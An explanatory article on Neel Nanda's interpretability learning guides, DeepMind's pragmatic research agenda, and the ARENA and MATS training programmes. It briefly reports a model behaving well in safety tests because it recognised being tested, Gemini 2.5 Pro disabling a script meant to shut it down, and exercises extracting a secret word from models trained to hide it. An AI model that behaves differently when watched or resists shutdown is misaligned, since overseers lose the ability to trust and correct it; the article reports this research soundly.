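The 2025 guide recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda reasons that people learn fastest where feedback is fast. A learner finds out within minutes whether an experiment runs, but may need months to find out whether an idea was any good. He therefore tells beginners to borrow ideas for now and practise running and interpreting experiments.

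One suggested project is to reproduce the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, then test whether this holds for another model. In another, the learner tries as many methods as possible to extract a secret word from models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep it secret.

Nanda divides a research project into exploration and understanding. Learners don't need a plan while exploring, but they should change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Once they have a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then design experiments to test them. He argues that exciting results deserve extra suspicion because most true results are dull and many false ones are exciting. After each project, learners should spend at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently.

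The projects then grow into sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, the learner moves to something else unless the work is going really well. People usually continue until they have a reason to stop, so reversing that default should keep them from spending months on their first ambitious idea. The drawback is that some good projects look unpromising after two weeks. At this stage Nanda expects people to generate their own ideas, compare their methods with strong, simple alternatives, and publish what they find, including well-analysed negative results. Public work also helps them find a mentor.

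### From full reverse engineering to pragmatic goals

The 2025 guide also has a different goal. Nanda wrote that the dream of reducing a whole model to something people can understand now seemed "basically doomed". He thought models had some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Researchers can often ignore that tail if they want something useful, but not if they want a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

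In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this view to choosing projects. They advised researchers to pick a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. Their leading example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The calculation is nearly the same as in the happy and sad steering exercise.

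Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without studying its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they made the priority clear in the prompt, it always complied.

Smith and colleagues often recommend that early-stage researchers choose a provisional task, explore for a few days, and change the task if necessary. They set a higher bar for research on GPT-2 Small because its quirks may not carry over to modern models. They also say self-repair, the behaviour of the backup heads, is an obstacle to full reverse engineering because it prevents researchers from getting clean information by deleting or changing components. Later updates from the team, including work by Engels, describe simple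 AI agents that find differences in behaviour between models. The team also traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example responses.

Other researchers still pursue the ambitious goal. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a full explanation could distinguish between hypotheses that look the same from outside, such as that a model is scheming or that it isn't. He also expects real understanding to outlast today's models, whereas a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. As evidence of progress, he notes that the circuit for "Mary" used more than two dozen whole heads and left the MLPs unexplained. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, each of which is a small part of a head.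 However, the team trained special models to be this sparse, so the comparison doesn't show that the same is possible for an existing model.

A sceptical reply to Gao's post holds that no one could keep all the detail of a large model in their head, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations hard to trust. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful, arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. Researchers can read and change every activation, which no biologist can do with a living brain. But people designed only the architecture and the training process, and the algorithms researchers want to understand were learned during training.

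*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability, which takes extra work, compete with methods that avoid that work. Projects then survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The DeepMind team's proposal partly answers this objection, because the task can be to test a prediction that follows from an explanation. The team also doesn't want ambitious work to stop and considers it one bet among several, and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post. A newcomer who prefers Gao's bet can also start small, since Gao reports that a person can often fully understand one of the sparse circuits in a day.

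## Use in ARENA, MATS and self-study, and the growth of the field

Callum McDougall, whose tutorials the guide recommends for the fundamentals, founded ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a London programme that teaches the machine learning skills needed for AI safety research. Its first course had five full-time participants and ran around late 2022, when Nanda was writing the guide, so the guide probably had little to do with ARENA's beginnings.

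The second course, ARENA 2.0, ran for six weeks from 22 May 2023, in offices ARENA shared with MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. O'Rourke and McDougall reported afterwards that participants spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, and that much of the material for this part came from Nanda's open-source work. The curriculum as a whole drew mainly on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp run by Redwood Research.

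Nanda in turn shared ARENA's exercises on Twitter, and the 15 MATS participants he was training that summer used them extensively. Six of the 15 named the exercises among their three most helpful resources.

In January 2026, ARENA devoted a week to building GPT models, TransformerLens, induction heads and the indirect object identification circuit, along with newer topics such as sparse autoencoders. Much of this material is still what a reader of the 2022 guide would study alone. Nanda was a guest speaker, and McDougall had joined his team at Google DeepMind.

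This shows that ARENA used Nanda's software and teaching material, but no known document shows ARENA or MATS assigning the 2022 guide itself. The clearest case of an organisation using the guide is Apart Research's hackathon, for which Nanda wrote the compressed version.

### What ARENA's participants reported

ARENA's eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, and 26 of the 27 people who started the course finished it. Participants rated their own skills out of 10 at the beginning and end, as in the previous course.

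| | ARENA 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the interpretability week alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Estimated time to learn the full content alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

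These ratings are good evidence that people left feeling much more capable, but weaker evidence of what the course added, because nobody surveyed a similar group who spent the same five weeks studying by themselves. Also, someone who discovers how large a subject is may give themselves a lower mark despite knowing more. When ARENA asked the 2026 participants about this, most of those on the eighth course thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves and two thought they had overestimated.

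Questions about particular tasks leave less room for this. On the eighth course, average confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and it's fairly clear what that task involves. But these ratings are still self-reported, and a test would measure learning better. O'Rourke and McDougall had already said in 2023 that they wanted measures other than self-reports.

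The 9.6-week figure equals the sum of participants' estimates of how long the four taught weeks would have taken them alone (2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3), so it leaves out the final week of projects. It should therefore be compared with four weeks of teaching, which would make the course about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone. The estimates are also guesses by people who hadn't tried studying the material alone, and some said they had got through only about half of the interpretability material.

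One ARENA participant wrote that they could have taught themselves the material nearly as fast, but that the program "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A written guide can give learners some structure, as Nanda tried to do with his success criteria, but it can't give them a programming partner or a teaching assistant.

### How Nanda chooses and trains MATS scholars

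In 2023 MATS, then called SERI MATS, began with four weeks of online training, with 10 hours a week for the first two weeks and 40 hours a week for the last two. A participant in Nanda's stream recalls in *SERI MATS* that people were expected to use this month to read about the research they hoped to do next.

Nanda now calls this stage the exploration phase. About 32 people take part online for five weeks and receive a stipend. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight of them, based largely on the sprint, for 12 weeks of in-person research. Each pair writes a paper and meets with him for 90 minutes a week. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gives the same number of places for a round that began in February 2026.

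Nanda's admissions run in parallel to MATS's own, according to *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the programme's applications. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he said he relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews. By August 2025 the task was to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of the applicant's choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. He wanted applicants to form a hypothesis, look for evidence for and against it, and teach him something new. Time spent learning the basics beforehand didn't count towards the limit.

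The task resembles the second half of the 2022 guide, but with a deadline. Someone who had spent a few weeks on the guide's small projects would have practised most of what Nanda was marking, though he didn't require applicants to have read the guide. He gave them a file to load into a language model. It contained about 600,000 tokens of library documentation, ARENA tutorials, important papers and some of his own posts. MATS similarly advises applicants to the wider programme to join a bootcamp such as ARENA, try independent projects and publish the results. It accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

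### What the scholars went on to do

Nanda wrote in August 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, including 15 at top conferences. MATS now says he has mentored about 60 scholars. One of the MATS papers is the refusal study that the 2025 guide suggests beginners reproduce.

Seven of Nanda's former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies by August 2025, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. This is an impressive record for a small programme, but Nanda picks people he expects to do well. Some, including Arthur Conmy, already had several good interpretability papers when they joined, but five of the eight scholars in the summer 2025 cohort had little experience in the field.

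The people Nanda turned down after the exploration phase would make a more useful comparison, since they came close to getting in. A fair number of them also did well, with some help. He said he had helped eight to ten from that cohort write papers based on their sprints, and five, possibly including some of the same people, found other MATS mentors.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how hard it is to credit any one resource. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists him as a scholar of Nanda's in its fifth cohort who now heads the Model Transparency team at the AI Security Institute. He also maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAELens. But Bloom was already mentoring ARENA participants' projects in the summer of 2023, before that cohort began. Nanda's software and mentoring clearly had a place in his career, but it is unknown whether the guide did.

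### People who learned alone

Many more people have used the free materials than have attended either programme. By the time of O'Rourke and McDougall's report, more than 2,800 people had visited ARENA's exercise site and over 300 had joined its Slack group, though these figures don't measure how many people finished any of the exercises.

First-hand accounts from people who followed the guide are scarce, and they mostly describe the start. One early reader told Nanda that the success criteria were very helpful. Commenting on the 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a recent graduate starting alone welcomed the advice but asked how long to spend comparing research areas before learning the basics of one. The learner who blogged about building GPT-2 got further, but none of these accounts covers a reader's progress from the first step to a finished research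 project.

Jay Bailey turned the problem list into a shared spreadsheet, which made it easier to see who was attempting the problems. People could leave their contact details beside a problem, look for collaborators and link to existing work. An entry shows that somebody intended to work on a problem, which is useful to others considering it, but many people probably signed up and then worked on something else.

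People who give up rarely write about it, so the available accounts are probably too positive. ARENA's staff see some of these people, and in the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a staff member posting as JamesH wrote that people generally struggle to get through ARENA's materials alone. Another commenter calculated that someone who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to finish.

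### How much the field has grown

Mechanistic interpretability has clearly grown since 2022, when it was tiny, though the field's boundaries are too vague for anyone to count its researchers precisely. By 2024 it had its own workshop at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and it had another at NeurIPS in 2025.

Figures from the training programmes give a rough idea of the field's growth. Nanda's training phase had 15 participants in the summer of 2023 and about 32 in each recent round. ARENA received about 330 applications for its fifth course, 280 for its sixth, 370 for its seventh and 571 for its eighth. Applications rose steeply over the last two courses, but many of the applicants may have had other interests, since ARENA also teaches reinforcement learning and how to test models for dangerous abilities.

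The field has also attracted investment. A research manager at MATS who posts as lovkush quoted an announcement by the interpretability company Goodfire that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. He wondered how this compared with all other spending on interpretability.

### The guide among other causes

Several other causes of the field's growth came before the guide. Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits had already given the field much of its vocabulary, and without open models such as GPT-2, beginners would have had no models to study. In its call for applicants to the January 2026 course, ARENA credited both Anthropic's papers and Nanda's work with advancing the field.

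The results of mentoring are the best documented. MATS reports more than 630 researchers across all its subjects, who have produced over 215 papers. One can name the scholars in Nanda's own stream, the papers they wrote and the jobs they took, but there is no comparable record for the guide's readers.

The guide's influence is hardest to separate from that of Nanda's other work, because he released and promoted the guide alongside his glossary and problem list. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk he described as "in part an ad" for the problem list, he referred anyone wondering how to begin to the guide. Someone who heard the talk, read the guide, installed TransformerLens and took a problem from the list could not easily tell which of these had mattered.

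A survey of what new researchers read first would help show the guide's influence. The closest substitute is the 2023 count in which six of Nanda's 15 trainees picked ARENA's material as a top resource, which is evidence for the tutorials rather than the guide. The guide may have helped people without a mentor or a place on a course the most, since they had nobody else to tell them what to learn next, but the programmes don't count these people.

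### Too many people in one subfield

O'Rourke and McDougall thought that good teaching material was drawing people to interpretability for the wrong reason in 2023. The subject took up a very large share of ARENA 2.0, and they attributed part of its popularity among new researchers to the abundance of material from programmes like their own.

They also thought the subject deserved some of that attention, because it gives quick feedback, has many open problems and needs little computing power or prior knowledge. Their remedy was to teach other subjects equally well. ARENA has since added a week on evaluating language models and, in 2026, material on AI control, or ways to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Nine of the 26 people on the eighth course still chose interpretability as their favourite part, more than chose any other subject, though one asked whether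 ARENA should reduce it as the industry's priorities changed.

Interpretability hasn't crowded out other work at MATS. MATS's *Summer 2023* reports that about a fifth of that cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability, compared with a third on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do. A fifth is a lot for one approach, but it was a minority even at the height of the enthusiasm for circuits. Crowding within the field may be the more serious problem, and Nanda has changed his advice to steer newcomers away from routine work on sparse autoencoders and new circuits.

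### Training people for capabilities work

The ability to build and modify language models is useful for making them more powerful (capabilities research) as well as for making them safe. One commenter on the ARENA 2.0 report said the program seemed to have trained a group of potential capabilities researchers. Another pointed out that safety jobs were fewer, less stable and worse paid, so people might take capabilities jobs even if they would rather not. The second commenter added that what participants did in the first year did little to predict where they would be in two or three.

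McDougall replied that ARENA had selected people who already knew about AI alignment, and that all of them had chosen projects related to it. He said their median estimate of their own chance of a career in technical AI safety was over 70%, and that all five full-time participants in the first course had gone on to work he was excited about. He said he would change his mind if check-ins a year or more later showed a nontrivial fraction of participants working on capabilities.

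An ARENA 2.0 participant then said in the discussion that there was a good chance they would work in capabilities the following year. They preferred alignment and were applying for jobs in it, but had been without full funding for months. They also defended McDougall, arguing that any course that produces competent technical researchers will teach skills that capabilities teams want.

This is one person's account, but it closely fits the second commenter's argument, because the risk came from the job market and had little to do with the participant's motives. Careful selection can't remove that risk. ARENA's latest results don't settle the matter either. Six of the 26 people on the eighth course had full-time safety jobs lined up, all secured before it started. Most of the others were applying or planning to apply, but those were intentions at the end of the course, when enthusiasm is probably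 at its highest.

O'Rourke and McDougall decided against adding several new subjects to the third course. One reason they gave was that good public teaching material on any of them might also help capabilities research. This is in tension with their plan to relieve the crowding in interpretability by teaching more of other subjects.

### Exercises or research sprints

lovkush, who has been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that its exercises train the wrong skills. An exercise is small and has a right answer, and a test tells the learner whether they have found it. A researcher has to choose the question, design the experiment and decide whether to believe the result. He proposes replacing the exercises with four research sprints of a week each, after an optional week on practical engineering, and making knowledge of ARENA's notebooks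 an entry requirement. He cites Nanda's advice to study the relevant material and then start on short projects.

One ARENA alumnus who had also completed MATS largely agreed. They wrote that solving the exercises had not made them much better at research, and that coding agents could now handle many of the details the notebooks teach. They said they had gained more from the people they met and from the confidence to try research.

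JamesH agreed that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but doubted that enough people would learn it alone to fill the places. Other programmes already offered research experience, and fewer taught the skills needed beforehand. Another commenter thought that participants would spend much of each week relearning the basics.

lovkush and JamesH agreed that the comparison is hard to measure, and neither had data on it. Their disagreement is mostly about whom ARENA should serve. lovkush thinks most of its participants are ready for research when they arrive, and eight of the 26 on the eighth course did come from AI safety work or fellowships. For someone who has never looked inside a transformer, a week-long sprint would mean learning the tools and the research skills at once.

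Nanda's guides have always put exercises first and projects second, and ARENA has moved a little towards that mix. It added a hackathon to its eighth course, which gave participants a second short research project in addition to the one in the final week, and they liked having both.
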